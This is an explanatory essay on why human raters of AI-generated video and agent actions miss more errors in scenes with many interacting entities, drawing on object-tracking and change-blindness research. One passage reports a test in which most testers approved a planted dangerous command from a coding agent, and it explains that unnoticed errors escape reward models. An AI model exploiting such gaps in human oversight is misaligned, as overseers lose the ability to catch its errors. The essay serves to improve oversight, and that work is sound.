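# How human judgment of AI outputs degrades as scenes contain more interacting entities

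## What raters are asked to check and how errors get missed

Raters are people who judge the images, videos, simulations and actions that AI systems produce, whether for training, evaluation or oversight. A rater may pick the better of two videos, score one video on a scale, or approve a command that a software agent is about to run. Raters miss errors, and they have more chances to miss them when an output contains many people and objects acting on one another.

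Developers use human ratings to compare systems and to train them. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* bases its results for the video generator Veo 3 on head-to-head comparisons by human raters. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), which refers readers to that card for its method, reports a win rate of 54.6% against a sibling model over 1,000 text prompts. In training, raters also choose between two outputs. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. An error that raters never mark therefore cannot lower the score. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) and *VA-Judger* (2026) both describe video generators trained this way. Chatbot developers also use raters. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) found that OpenAI was hiring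 hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies.

AI models now do part of the judging, and people check the models. In *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), an AI model supplied the training reward, and its choices matched the majority of three human raters on 92.0% of 600 video pairs. For systems in use, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that human overseers can detect anomalies and override the output. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the systems in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Such checks can be weak. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands, and the experimenters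 replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The experimenters knew exactly where the error was, which is rare in this field. However, the testers judged single commands, not crowded scenes, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check.

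### Four kinds of error in one kitchen

An entity is a person, object or agent in an output that can be right or wrong on its own. An interaction is a relation between entities that can itself be wrong, such as a collision, a hand-over or a grasp. For example, in a ten-second generated video of a restaurant kitchen, the six cooks the prompt asked for handle a cup, a knife, a pan and a plate between them. That makes ten entities, not counting the walls and worktops.

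If the cook at the stove has six fingers, the error is in one entity at one moment, and a rater can see it by pausing on the right frame and looking only at that cook. If another cook's shirt turns from blue to green, the error is in one entity over time. No single frame is wrong, so the rater has to remember the earlier colour. If a cup passes through a hand, the error is between entities, and each may look right on its own. If a seventh cook stands at the back when there should be six, the error is in the scene as a whole. Every person and every contact may look right, and the rater has to count the cooks to find the error.

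Researchers who catalogue video errors make similar but not identical distinctions. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Frames*, separate abnormal appearance (extra limbs, deformed faces) from abnormal interaction, mainly solid objects that penetrate each other or fuse. Seven of their eight categories concern appearance. Their 34 professional annotators and reviewers worked on still frames, which can show a sixth finger but not a shirt changing colour. *Skyra* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated video, lists faulty interactions separately from vanishing objects and people whose identity changes. Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight*, put objects that pass through each other in the same category as jittery movement, so their totals cannot show how often interactions go wrong.

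Rating forms tend to merge all this into a few scores. Raters for *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-shot videos, give eleven scores from 1 to 5, only one of which covers the physical credibility of motion, deformation, contact and interaction. The top score means that all observable actions and interactions are credible, so a rater who gives it to a kitchen scene is vouching for every grasp in it. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) uses a four-point scale, with the lowest score for clipping (solid things sinking into each other), floating, objects that appear or disappear, and impossible motion. Raters who give less than 4 must also describe the problem and name its category. This provides a good record of the errors raters noticed, but no record of errors in a video that got a 4 because nobody noticed them.

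### How much there is to check

Each of n entities can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The kitchen has 10 entities and therefore 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, of which 15 are two cooks, 24 are a cook and an object, and 6 are two objects.

| Entities | Possible pairs | Entities plus pairs | The same, checked once in each of ten seconds |
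|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 550 |

Ten entities are five times as many as two, but they form 45 times as many pairs. Raters also need to keep checking those pairs throughout a clip, because errors can be brief. Chinchure and colleagues collected 1,604 errors in 600 generated clips that averaged 6.5 seconds, and the errors lasted about 2.5 seconds on average, as marked by annotators. A rater who checks a cup only in the first second will miss a hand that passes through it in the eighth.

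All these numbers are upper bounds, since most pairs never interact. Suppose one cook hands the cup to another while three others hold the knife, the pan and the plate. The hand-over involves three pairs (giver and cup, receiver and cup, giver and receiver) and the other objects add one pair each, which makes six interactions out of 45 possible ones. If every new cook brings only one or two contacts, the number of interactions grows roughly in proportion to the number of entities, not its square. But the rater still has to check the other 39 pairs, because two cooks who only walk past each other can fuse for a few frames, which can't be ruled out without looking. People can follow only a few moving objects at once, so a rater can't check every pair in a single viewing.

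### Hit rate, false alarm rate and sensitivity

The hit rate is the share of errors present that a rater reports. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the rater reports as errors. Both are necessary, because a rater who condemns every video has a hit rate of 100% and is no use to anyone. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for judgments of this type, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime:

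d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone whose hit rate equals their false alarm rate has a d-prime of 0, however many errors they flag. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) pairs d-prime with the criterion, which is minus half the sum of the z values for the hit rate and the false alarm rate. A lower criterion means that a person reports errors more readily.

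In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), lay people judged whether images of the kind a party might submit as legal evidence were real or synthetic. They caught 70.9% of the fake receipts and only 56.9% of the fake photographs of damaged electronics, but they also rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, against 31.2% of the real electronics photographs. These rates give a d-prime of 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52 for receipts and 0.17 + 0.49 = 0.66 for electronics. People were more inclined to call receipts fake, which raised their hit rate, but they were slightly worse at telling real receipts from fake ones.

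A study of crowded scenes could make the same mistake. If raters grow more suspicious as scenes get more crowded, the hit rate may hold steady while sensitivity drops. If they grow more lenient, the hit rate falls even though they can tell good from bad as well as before. Small samples can also cause a problem, because z of 100% is infinite. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) adds 0.5 to each count to avoid this. For one AI model with a perfect hit rate, the correction moved d-prime from 5.50 to 3.41, so near-perfect scores deserve little weight in comparisons.

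### Agreement is not accuracy

Computing a hit rate requires knowing which outputs contain errors, and with ordinary generated videos nobody knows. Researchers often report inter-annotator agreement instead, that is, how far raters give the same answer. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only at chance level. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that it works for any number of raters, for several kinds of scale and with missing ratings. Reporting it is fairly recent in image generation. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers and found that 20 used human evaluation and none reported agreement. In their own pilot, alpha for how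 real an image looked was 0.18 with generic questions and 0.39 with more specific ones. *MotionInsight* (2026) reports higher values for video, with 0.80 for object consistency, 0.74 for physical plausibility and 0.68 for motion continuity.

None of these values measures how many errors the raters caught. Suppose three raters watch 100 kitchen videos. In 50 of them a cook in the foreground has six fingers, and in the other 50 a cup slips through a hand in the background. All three raters flag the first 50 videos and pass the rest. They never disagree, so alpha is 1, but their hit rate is only 50%. James makes the general point that agreement demonstrates reliability but does not establish validity.

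Crowding could even increase agreement between raters. If one rater in three catches an error in a sparse scene, the raters disagree, but that disagreement disappears once the scene is so full that nobody catches the error. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Otani and colleagues found that agreement on realism, measured by alpha, fell from 0.41 for images made from ordinary photo captions to 0.13 for images made from deliberately difficult prompts. They suspect that the second set was harder to judge, which is plausible, but the difficult prompts also included rare words and misspellings, so the drop cannot be attributed to more entities.

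### Gradual or sudden

Planting known errors in videos makes it possible to check whether raters notice them. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) altered generated videos in one respect at a time, for instance by shuffling the order of segments, and showed raters each altered video alongside the original. The raters' judgments matched the planted difference in 347 of 360 cases (96.4%). People appear to do far worse when they look for errors unaided in ordinary generated clips. When Chinchure and colleagues gave 80 of their clips to new annotators, the annotators' descriptions matched only 34.4% of the errors already recorded. But several annotators had compiled that list over two rounds, and few people will write out a long list of faults, so 34.4% does not cleanly measure how many errors a person can notice. The tasks also differed in nearly every way. Most changes in the controlled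 study ran through the whole clip, and raters had a video to compare it with, while the annotators had to find local faults with nothing to compare against. Neither study varied the number of entities.

An experiment could settle whether the hit rate for the same error falls as entities are added, and whether the fall is gradual or sudden. Raters would see a cup pass through a hand in a kitchen with two, five or ten entities, with the error's size on the screen, position and duration held fixed. They would also see the same kitchens without the error, to measure false alarms.

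In a toy model, a rater can follow exactly five entities, picks them at random and judges them perfectly. This rater misses nothing in scenes with up to five entities. With ten, the rater follows the six-fingered cook only half the time. Catching the cup passing through the hand requires following both the cup and the cook, which happens only 22% of the time (10 of the 45 possible pairs). Real raters do not pick at random, and many can replay the video. But if capacity is roughly fixed, ratings are safe up to a limit, beyond which raters miss errors between entities more often than errors within one. If attention instead spreads over everything in view, each added entity makes ratings slightly less reliable, with no safe limit.

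## Tracking several moving objects at once

Psychologists use a laboratory task called multiple-object tracking, which Zenon Pylyshyn and R. W. Storm introduced in 1988, to measure how many moving objects a person can follow at once. Participants follow plain shapes and do not look for errors, so the results apply only indirectly to rating AI outputs.

### A trial and how to score it

*How many objects can you track?* (Alvarez and Franconeri, 2007) uses a typical version of the task. Eight identical circles appear on a screen, and four of them blink for two seconds to mark them as the targets. All eight then move around for 12 seconds. When they stop, the participant clicks on the four they believe are the targets. The eyes can rest on only one circle at a time, so the participant has to follow the others by attention alone. Anyone who loses a target cannot find it again by its appearance.

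People who lose a target guess, and some guesses are right, so the raw score is too generous. Suppose there are m circles, n of them targets, and the participant really follows C targets. They click on those C and then guess n − C times among the m − C circles that remain. Of those remaining circles, n − C are targets, so each guess is right with probability (n − C)/(m − C). The expected share of targets found is:

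P = [C + (n − C) × (n − C)/(m − C)] / n

With four targets among eight circles, a participant who follows three will click on those three and guess once among the other five. The expected number correct is 3 + 1 × 1/5 = 3.2 out of 4, or 80%. Experimenters know P and want C, so they solve the equation the other way round. When half the circles are targets, it reduces to:

C = n × (2 − 1/P)

A score of 80% gives 4 × (2 − 1.25) = 3 targets, as it should. A score of 60% gives only 1.3 targets, although the participant clicked on 2.4 correct circles on average, and 50% gives zero. The formula assumes people know nothing about where the non-targets are. Alvarez and Franconeri tried other assumptions, which changed the capacities but not how they differed between conditions. The estimated capacity, C, can't be larger than the number of targets, n, so a trial with four targets can't show whether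 someone could have followed six.

### Eight slow objects or one fast one

Several early studies found that people could track about four objects. Other attention tasks showed the same limit, and some psychologists concluded that the visual system can handle a fixed number of objects at once. Alvarez and Franconeri tested this by varying speed. They showed participants 16 circles, marked one to eight of them as targets, and let participants adjust the speed to find the fastest at which they could follow every target for about five seconds. If people had four independent trackers, this top speed would be the same for one to four targets and would drop only with five or more.

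The top speed at which people could track the targets fell with every target added, from one to eight. Going from one target to two lowered it by 30%, and there was no distinct change at four. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of targets, the speeds lay almost exactly on a straight line that reached zero at about eight targets. On such a line, each doubling lowers the top speed by a third of the single-target speed, so people can track two targets at about two-thirds of that speed, four at about one-third, and eight only if they hardly move.

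The participants had set these speeds themselves, so Alvarez and Franconeri checked them in a second session. The circles moved for six seconds at each person's own top speed, then one circle turned red and the participant said whether it was a target. About 94% of the answers were correct, regardless of the number of targets. A person who followed 88% of the targets, or about seven out of eight, and answered "not a target" for every other circle would score 94%. So "eight objects" is a slight overstatement, and it applies only to objects that barely move. Poor eyesight can't explain the results, because people could follow one circle at speeds that were too fast for them to follow two.

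### Why the number changes

Pylyshyn explained the limit by proposing a small, fixed set of mental pointers, each of which sticks to an object and moves with it. The best evidence for this is that early studies agreed on a limit of about four objects. But if the pointers work independently, a second target should not slow anyone down. Alvarez and Franconeri also cite findings that people can track more objects after playing video games, or when they imagine the targets as the corners of a shape, and it is unclear why either would create new pointers. The pointers might share a limited resource, which would explain the effect of speed. But performance should then break down once there are more targets than pointers, and Alvarez and Franconeri saw no such break.

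Many researchers instead think that people divide a resource among the targets, and that fast objects need more of it. Holcombe and Chen (2011), in *Exhausting attentional tracking resources with a single fast-moving object*, took this to its extreme. Participants looked at a central point while four discs circled it, two on an inner ring and two on an outer ring. They followed either one disc or one disc on each ring. A second target lowered the top speed by 0.46 revolutions per second on average, even when the rings were so far apart that discs on different rings never came within 7 degrees of each other. (A degree of visual angle is about a centimetre on a screen 57 cm away.)

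Holcombe and Chen compared these results with the scores people would get if they followed only one of the two discs and guessed about the other. Someone who scores 95% with one target would then score (95 + 50)/2 = 72.5% with two. At slow speeds the participants did better than this, so they were clearly following both discs. At high speeds they did no better, which suggests that following one fast disc took all their attention. In a second experiment they did even worse than the guessing model predicts, perhaps because they split their attention between the two discs and lost both. Only six people took part in each experiment, and two of those in the first were the authors, but all six showed the effect in both experiments.

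A second target lowers the top tracking speed much less when it is on the other side of the point of gaze from the first. In another of Holcombe and Chen's experiments, eight people followed two discs, and the second disc lowered the top speed more when both were in the same half of the visual field than when there was one in each half. In a follow-up with one disc to the left and one to the right, the top speed was 1.98 revolutions per second for one target and 1.85 for two, a difference that could be due to chance. Each half of the visual field seems to have a largely separate limit, probably because each half of the brain handles the opposite side. The dividing line moves with the eyes, so a rater who looks midway between the stove and the sink has one cook in each half, but a rater who looks at the far wall may have both cooks in the same half.

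Steven Franconeri, who had argued for a shared resource in 2007, later proposed that the limit is spacing. Objects are harder to pick out when others are close by, which psychologists call crowding. According to Holcombe and Chen, crowding normally happens only when a neighbour is nearer than half the object's distance from the point of gaze. A hand 10 degrees from where the rater is looking can therefore be crowded by anything within 5 degrees of it. Scimeca and Franconeri (2014), in *Selecting and tracking multiple objects*, argue that crowding and similar interference can explain all the limits, because more targets in the same space are closer together and faster objects have more near misses. They report that speed made no difference once experimenters kept the number of near misses the same at every speed. Franconeri also found that people tracked just as accurately on a display four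 times as large with objects moving four times as fast, but less accurately when the objects were moved closer together.

Researchers agree that crowding makes tracking harder. In the experiment with four targets among eight circles, Alvarez and Franconeri varied how close the circles could come to each other. At 14 degrees per second, participants tracked 3.5 targets when the circles stayed far apart and 2.4 when they could nearly touch. At half that speed, the number fell only from 3.6 to 3.3.

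Crowding seems unlikely to explain everything. Holcombe and Chen kept their discs far apart, and in their second experiment the discs travelled the same total distance at every speed, which should have kept the number of near misses constant. Yet the top speed at which people could track the discs fell from 1.63 revolutions per second with one target to 1.14 with two. Scimeca and Franconeri accept that interference may have to reach across an entire half of the visual field to account for all the results. That would make their theory difficult to distinguish from one based on a shared resource.

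Part of the difficulty comes from uncertainty about which object is which, rather than from limited attention. In *Explaining human multiple object tracking as resource-constrained approximate inference*, Vul, Frank and colleagues built a computer model that tracks about as well as the available information allows. At each moment the model receives slightly blurred positions and speeds for all the objects, without labels. It predicts each object's new position as a bell curve around the most likely spot, then matches the observed objects to the predictions. The curves are wider for fast objects. When objects are close together, several fit the same curve, and the model mixes them up. In an experiment, ten people adjusted the spacing until they could just follow three objects out of six. They needed more room at higher speeds, and so did the model, even though it had no limit on attention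 or memory.

However, this model could not explain why following eight of 16 objects is harder than following four of 16, because the picture, and therefore the blur, is the same in both cases. To reproduce the effect, Vul and colleagues had to add noise that grows with the square root of the number of targets, as if people had a fixed number of glances to share out. With four targets, each gets a quarter of the glances, which makes its position half as precise as a single target's. The best argument for combining the explanations is that blur can account for much of the effect of speed and spacing, but the effect of the number of targets seems to require a resource that people divide among them.

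Researchers have not settled what that resource is. Attention might jump from target to target or cover them all at once. Scimeca and Franconeri describe a later experiment by Holcombe and Chen in which people could tell a single target from its lookalikes as long as no more than about seven objects a second passed the same spot. The limit fell to four a second with two targets and 2.6 with three. These results are close to the 7, 3.5 and 2.3 expected if a single spotlight of attention visited each target in turn, but Scimeca and Franconeri also cite evidence that people follow several objects simultaneously. According to Wikipedia's *Multiple Object Tracking*, each half of the brain largely sets its own limit, and general thinking can also help, for instance by predicting where a single target will go.

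The dispute matters less for rating than it might seem, because there would be a safe number of entities for raters only if pointers were fixed, and the evidence for fixed pointers is the weakest.

### Knowing where a target is but not which one

People often know where the targets are without knowing which is which. Experimenters show this by giving each object a number, picture or colour at the start and hiding it while the objects move. Participants can still point out the targets afterwards, but according to Scimeca and Franconeri they have little idea which identity belongs to which target. One study found that people could track at most two identities, and another put the limit between 1.4 and 2.6. When objects stay still, people can remember the properties of three or four.

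Scimeca and Franconeri suggest that the brain stores objects' identities separately from their positions, and that linking the two requires focusing attention on one object at a time. People could then keep track of several positions while losing track of which object is at each one. This account would also fit a finding that people remember slightly more identities when the targets are spread over both halves of the visual field.

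This could make one error in generated video particularly easy to miss. Suppose two of the six cooks, both in white jackets, cross in front of the stove and come out with each other's faces. The number of cooks is still right, both move smoothly, and no single frame looks wrong. A rater who knows only that one cook went left and one went right has no reason to object. To catch the swap, the rater has to remember which cook went which way and, as a separate task, notice that the face has changed.

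The lower limit could matter when two of the six cooks swap, which can happen in 15 ways. A rater who keeps track of two identities, chosen at random, would be following at least one of the swapped cooks in 9 of those cases (60%). If raters could keep track of four identities, as they often can with positions, they would be following at least one in 14 cases (93%).

Real raters could do better or worse than this. They can look again at a cook's face, which usually stays visible in a video, whereas the experimenters hid the objects' identities. Cooks also differ in height, hair and clothing. When Vul and colleagues gave each object a colour that changed only slowly, nine participants could track objects packed more closely together, so distinctive clothing probably helps. But nobody tells raters in advance which cooks to remember, and people are poor at following things that go out of sight.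 Scimeca and Franconeri report that when objects vanish and reappear, people lose them more often the farther they reappear from where they vanished, even if the new position fits their path. Raters may well lose a cook who walks behind a tall shelf and comes out at the other end.

### Tracking in the kitchen

A rater can spot the sixth finger without tracking anything, and the seventh cook too if one frame shows the whole crew. But if cooks walk in and out, the rater has to know whether the person coming in on the left is the one who just went out on the right. When a cook's shirt turns from blue to green, the rater can easily tell that it's the same cook if he stays at the stove, but less easily if he has walked through a group in the meantime. The cup that passes through a hand requires the most tracking, because the rater has to follow both the cup and the hand.

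Pausing a video removes the motion but not the crowding. Scimeca and Franconeri report that people viewing still displays can attend to seven or eight places at once if the places are far apart, but only two or three if they are close together. A still frame can also hide an error. For example, a cup that overlaps a hand may look like an ordinary grasp until the next frames show the cup coming out the other side of the hand.

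Replaying a clip lets the rater follow different entities each time. Someone who can follow four at once needs three viewings to cover all ten entities in the kitchen. Covering all 45 pairs takes at least eight viewings, or 80 seconds for a ten-second clip, because each viewing covers only six pairs. A rater who can follow only two entities at a time needs 45 viewings, which take seven and a half minutes. Replaying therefore helps raters catch errors within one entity much more than errors between entities, unless they already know which pairs are likely to touch.

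Theories of tracking disagree about whether slow motion should help. If the spacing between objects is the only limit, slowing a clip should hardly help, because the objects still pass just as close to each other. It should help a lot if people divide a resource among the objects and fast ones use more of it. The closest test is Holcombe and Chen's second experiment, in which the discs made 3.6 revolutions at every speed, much as they would in one clip played at different rates. Participants were far more accurate at the slow speeds. This favours giving raters a slow-motion control, at least for fast movements such as chopping or throwing. Enlarging the picture probably helps tracking less, since Franconeri found no loss on the larger display but reported no gain. It does make small details such as fingers easier to see.

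These results also show why it would be a mistake to tell raters that they can handle four entities, or any other number:

| What people have to do | How many they manage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Follow objects that barely move | up to 8 | Alvarez and Franconeri |
| Follow very fast objects | 1 | Alvarez and Franconeri |
| Follow 4 targets at 14 degrees per second, well apart | 3.5 | Alvarez and Franconeri |
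| The same, with objects nearly touching | 2.4 | Alvarez and Franconeri |
| Remember which moving object is which | 1.4 to 2.6 | Scimeca and Franconeri |
| Attend to still places, well apart | 7 to 8 | Scimeca and Franconeri |
| Attend to still places, close together | 2 to 3 | Scimeca and Franconeri |

One kitchen video can contain most of these conditions. A cook who crosses a picture 30 cm wide in three seconds moves at about 10 degrees per second for a rater sitting 57 cm away, which is between the two speeds in the experiment with four targets. Hands move faster than that, and pans on a stove don't move at all. Raters can also move their eyes, which Vul and colleagues did not allow in their experiments. They point out that eye movements let people choose what to see sharply. But raters have to work out which objects matter while watching, whereas laboratory participants know from the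 start.

A test of raters on kitchens with two, five and ten entities therefore has to control speed and spacing as well as number. Adding cooks to a picture of the same size also pushes them closer together. If the hit rate then falls, crowding around the cup could be the cause, and the rater might have much less trouble with the same ten entities in a wider kitchen.

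## Noticing that something in a scene has changed

A rater can follow a cook around the kitchen and still miss an error in the cook's appearance. To notice that the cook's blue shirt has turned green, the rater has to compare it with how it looked a moment ago. People often miss changes when something hides the moment they happen, even if the change is large and they expect one. Psychologists call this change blindness.

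### The flicker task

*To See or Not to See* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 1997) introduced a simple way to produce change blindness. A computer alternates between a photograph and an altered copy in which one thing has moved, vanished or changed colour. It shows each picture twice before switching to the other, for 240 milliseconds each time, with a grey screen for 80 milliseconds after each showing. The sequence runs for up to a minute. Participants look wherever they like, press a key when they see the change, and then describe it so the experimenters can tell whether they guessed.

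An abrupt change normally produces a small motion signal that draws attention to the right spot. The flash of the grey screen produces motion signals everywhere, so the one from the change is lost among them and people have to search for it.

Rensink and colleagues also tested whether people search the interesting parts of a scene first. They had five other people briefly describe each photograph, and counted a thing as central if at least three of them mentioned it and marginal if none did. Participants took 4.7 seconds on average to find central changes and 10.9 seconds to find marginal ones, even though the marginal changes covered a larger area. Some marginal changes took more than 50 seconds to find. Without the grey screens, participants found changes in 0.9 seconds on average, and were as quick with marginal changes as with central ones.

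Only ten people took part in each experiment, but further tests ruled out simpler explanations. Showing each picture for 560 milliseconds without a break, which gave people more time to memorise it, barely helped. Naming the changing object beforehand helped a lot, so the flicker had not made the object hard to see. When these cues were always correct, people found marginal changes about as fast as central ones. Without a cue, a rater would probably notice a change in the cook at the stove well before a change in the pans on the back wall. Adding entities to a scene may make this worse, because a short description can mention only a few things, so most of the added entities will be marginal.

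### Search time by number of items

It is hard to say how many items a photograph contains, so *Visual Search for Change* (Rensink, 2000) used displays of 2, 6 or 10 rectangles. In half the trials, one rectangle kept switching between horizontal and vertical, and participants had to say as quickly as possible whether anything was changing. The average spacing was about the same in all displays, so those with more rectangles were not more crowded.

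The time people needed rose in an almost perfectly straight line as rectangles were added. When each display lasted 80 milliseconds, every extra rectangle added 48 milliseconds if there was a change to find and 115 if there was not. The second figure should be about twice the first if people check the items one by one and stop when they find the change. They find it halfway through on average, so an extra item adds half a check. If nothing is changing, they have to check everything, so an extra item adds a full check. A straight line does not prove that people check items one by one, since checking several at once can also take longer when there are more of them.

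The expected time for n items is:

T = baseline + slope × (n − 1)

The baseline time for a single item was about 562 milliseconds plus 0.95 times the display time, or 638 milliseconds for 80-millisecond displays. At that display time, each additional item adds 48 milliseconds when there is a change, so finding a change among ten items should take 638 + 9 × 48 = 1,070 milliseconds. With 800-millisecond displays, the baseline is 1,322 milliseconds, and each additional item adds 85 milliseconds when there is a change and 174 milliseconds when there isn't.

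| Items | Change, 80 ms displays | No change, 80 ms displays | Change, 800 ms displays | No change, 800 ms displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 s | 1.10 s | 1.66 s | 2.02 s |
| 10 | 1.07 s | 1.67 s | 2.09 s | 2.89 s |
| 20 | 1.55 s | 2.82 s | 2.94 s | 4.63 s |

The times for 20 items are extrapolated, assuming the line stays straight beyond ten items, the most Rensink tested. The times themselves mean little for video, since people took far longer with photographs. The straight line is more informative, because it means each added item makes the search a little longer and search doesn't suddenly break down at any number of items.

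Rensink also estimated how many rectangles people could compare each time the display switched. Someone who remembers one rectangle across the blank can check one per switch, and someone who remembers two can search twice as fast. So:

items held = time between switches / time for a full check of one item

With 800-millisecond displays and 120-millisecond blanks, the display switched every 920 milliseconds. A full check took 170 milliseconds per item, twice the search slope of 85, which gives a capacity of 920/170 = 5.4 items. Rensink's estimate was about 5.5. With 80-millisecond displays, the same calculation gives 2.1, because people had no time to take in more. Capacity also varied between people, with a median of 4.2 items for the six with the lowest capacity and 8 for the other six. When rectangles switched between black and white instead of turning, the estimate rose to about nine,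 perhaps because people grouped several rectangles together.

In the flicker task the change keeps repeating, but in a video a shirt may change colour only once. If a rater can remember only five entities across that change, their hit rate should fall once the scene has more than five, as in the earlier toy model.

*Stimulus determinants of the phenomenon of change blindness* (Gusev, Mikhaylova and Utochkin, 2014) cites a study by Steven Luck and Edward Vogel in which people looked for a single change among coloured squares. Correct answers fell from about 95% with four squares to 65% with 12. If half the trials contained a change, and people answered "no change" whenever they saw none, someone who remembered C of n squares would score (1 + C/n)/2 on average. Both scores then give a memory capacity of 3.6 squares.

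People miss more changes in scenes with more objects even when the change repeats. Gusev and colleagues gave 78 people a flicker task with 5 or 20 squares and let them watch for as long as they liked. When the squares formed a regular pattern, going from 5 to 20 lowered the share of correct answers from 97% to 81% for squares that appeared or disappeared, from 96% to 80% for squares that moved, and from 85% to 38% for squares that changed colour. The larger displays contained more similar colours, which may explain part of the drop for colour changes. But when the squares were scattered, people also missed the same green-to-red change more often, 53% of the time with 20 squares and 23% with five. Since they had unlimited time, they presumably stopped looking too soon. Raters who can replay a video may also stop too soon.

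### What people remember after looking away

Rensink compares attention to a hand that can hold a few objects. People can tell whether an object has changed while attention holds it, but they lose their visual memory of it once attention lets go. Seven experiments published in 2006 support this. The experimenters directed people's attention to certain objects before changing them. People couldn't detect changes that happened after their attention had left an object and before it came back. They could remember fewer than four objects well enough to notice a change, including in natural pictures. If that holds for video, a rater who has carefully inspected all six cooks still can't tell whether the shirts of at least two of them have changed.

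There is evidence that people remember details of objects they have already looked at. *Accurate visual memory for previously attended objects* reports experiments in which an object in a natural scene changed during an eye movement, after the participant had looked at it and then looked away. Participants noticed when the object became a different kind of object, was replaced by another of the same kind, or rotated. They also remembered its details in later tests.

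Both findings could be right if people often store what they saw but fail to compare it with what they see now. *A major role for retrieval and/or comparison in the set-size effects* reports that people detected changes about 6% less well with two items than with one. The drop was smaller when a cue between the two displays showed which item mattered. The cue came too late to help people see or store the items, so it must have helped them retrieve or compare them. This would be better for rating than if the memory were lost, because a rater who has stored the colour of a shirt might still catch the error when asked about it. With nothing stored, the rater would have to watch the clip again.

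### When nothing hides the change

When a change happens in full view, people notice it just as well with many items as with few, but more items make it harder to tell which one changed. In *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification* (Hughes, Caplovitz and colleagues, 2012), six people saw a ring of 3, 6, 12 or 18 coloured shapes for half a second, and then one shape vanished with no blank in between. They noticed 99.7% of these changes, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. They could nearly always name the missing shape when there had been three shapes, but only about half the time when there had been 18.

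In another experiment, one of 18 shapes changed. People noticed 99.0% of changes in shape and 80.7% of changes in colour. When they noticed a change, they could name the original item only 18.5% of the time. A rater might therefore notice that a cook has changed without knowing that the cook's shirt used to be blue. Replaying the clip solves this, since the rater now knows where to look.

All the other shapes stood still in these experiments. Hughes and colleagues name slow changes and many simultaneous changes as exceptions, because slow changes produce too little signal and simultaneous ones too much. A scene with six busy cooks probably comes close to the second exception, since their arms, pans and steam constantly produce motion signals. A shirt that suddenly changes colour may well go unnoticed there, though it would be hard to miss in a still kitchen.

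### Noise instead of limited capacity

George and Flombaum (2026), in the conference poster *Attention in crisis*, explain flicker results without assuming any limit on attention. They attribute the difficulty of spotting changes to the way the visual system pools information, combining features over areas that grow with distance from the point of gaze. Such pooling is also a common explanation of crowding. It can hide a real change, and it can also make unchanged parts of a picture seem to change, which George and Flombaum call change noise.

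One study used a computer model of pooling to predict how long people would take to find changes in flickering photographs. Subtracting the model's pooled description of one picture from that of the other cancelled out the unchanged areas and left only the real change, but the result did not predict search times. The study then used the model to generate new versions of both pictures that matched the pooled descriptions but differed in detail, so the unchanged areas no longer cancelled out. The difference between these versions correlated strongly with search times. People seem to take longer to find a change when much of the rest of the picture also appears to change.

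George and Flombaum also found that the pictures that took people longest the right way up tended to take longest upside down. They conclude that the structure of the picture matters more than attention. But the correlation doesn't rule out an effect of attention, and Rensink and colleagues found that a word naming the changed object was enough to speed people up. George and Flombaum accept that attention helps, but think it helps by reducing noise from elsewhere in the picture.

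Rensink's experiment with rectangles cannot show whether extra entities themselves make a change harder to notice or whether the noise they add does. Keeping the spacing constant ruled out tighter packing as the cause, but every extra rectangle could still add change noise. A better test would add visual clutter without adding entities. If noise is the cause, steam or a patterned wall could hide a changed shirt just as effectively as four more cooks, and the number of entities would be a poor measure of how hard a video is to rate.

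### Errors nobody is looking for

Participants in the flicker task know that something will change. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) tested what people notice without that warning. Observers watched videos of three players in white and three in black passing basketballs, and counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game and stayed in view for five seconds. Of 192 observers, 46% failed to report this, even when the experimenters asked about it directly. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people miss a fully visible but unexpected object because they are concentrating on something else.

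Half of the videos showed see-through players, which made the visitor harder to spot, but 33% of observers missed the visitor even in the ordinary videos. Across all the videos, the share who missed it rose from 36% to 55% when observers had to count bounced and thrown passes separately. Of the observers counting the white team's passes, 73% missed the black gorilla, compared with 42% of those watching the black team. So a rater who is checking hands for extra fingers may not see a ladle floating behind the cooks, especially if it looks nothing like a hand. The experiment made the task harder but always used six players, so it doesn't show whether a more crowded scene has the same effect.

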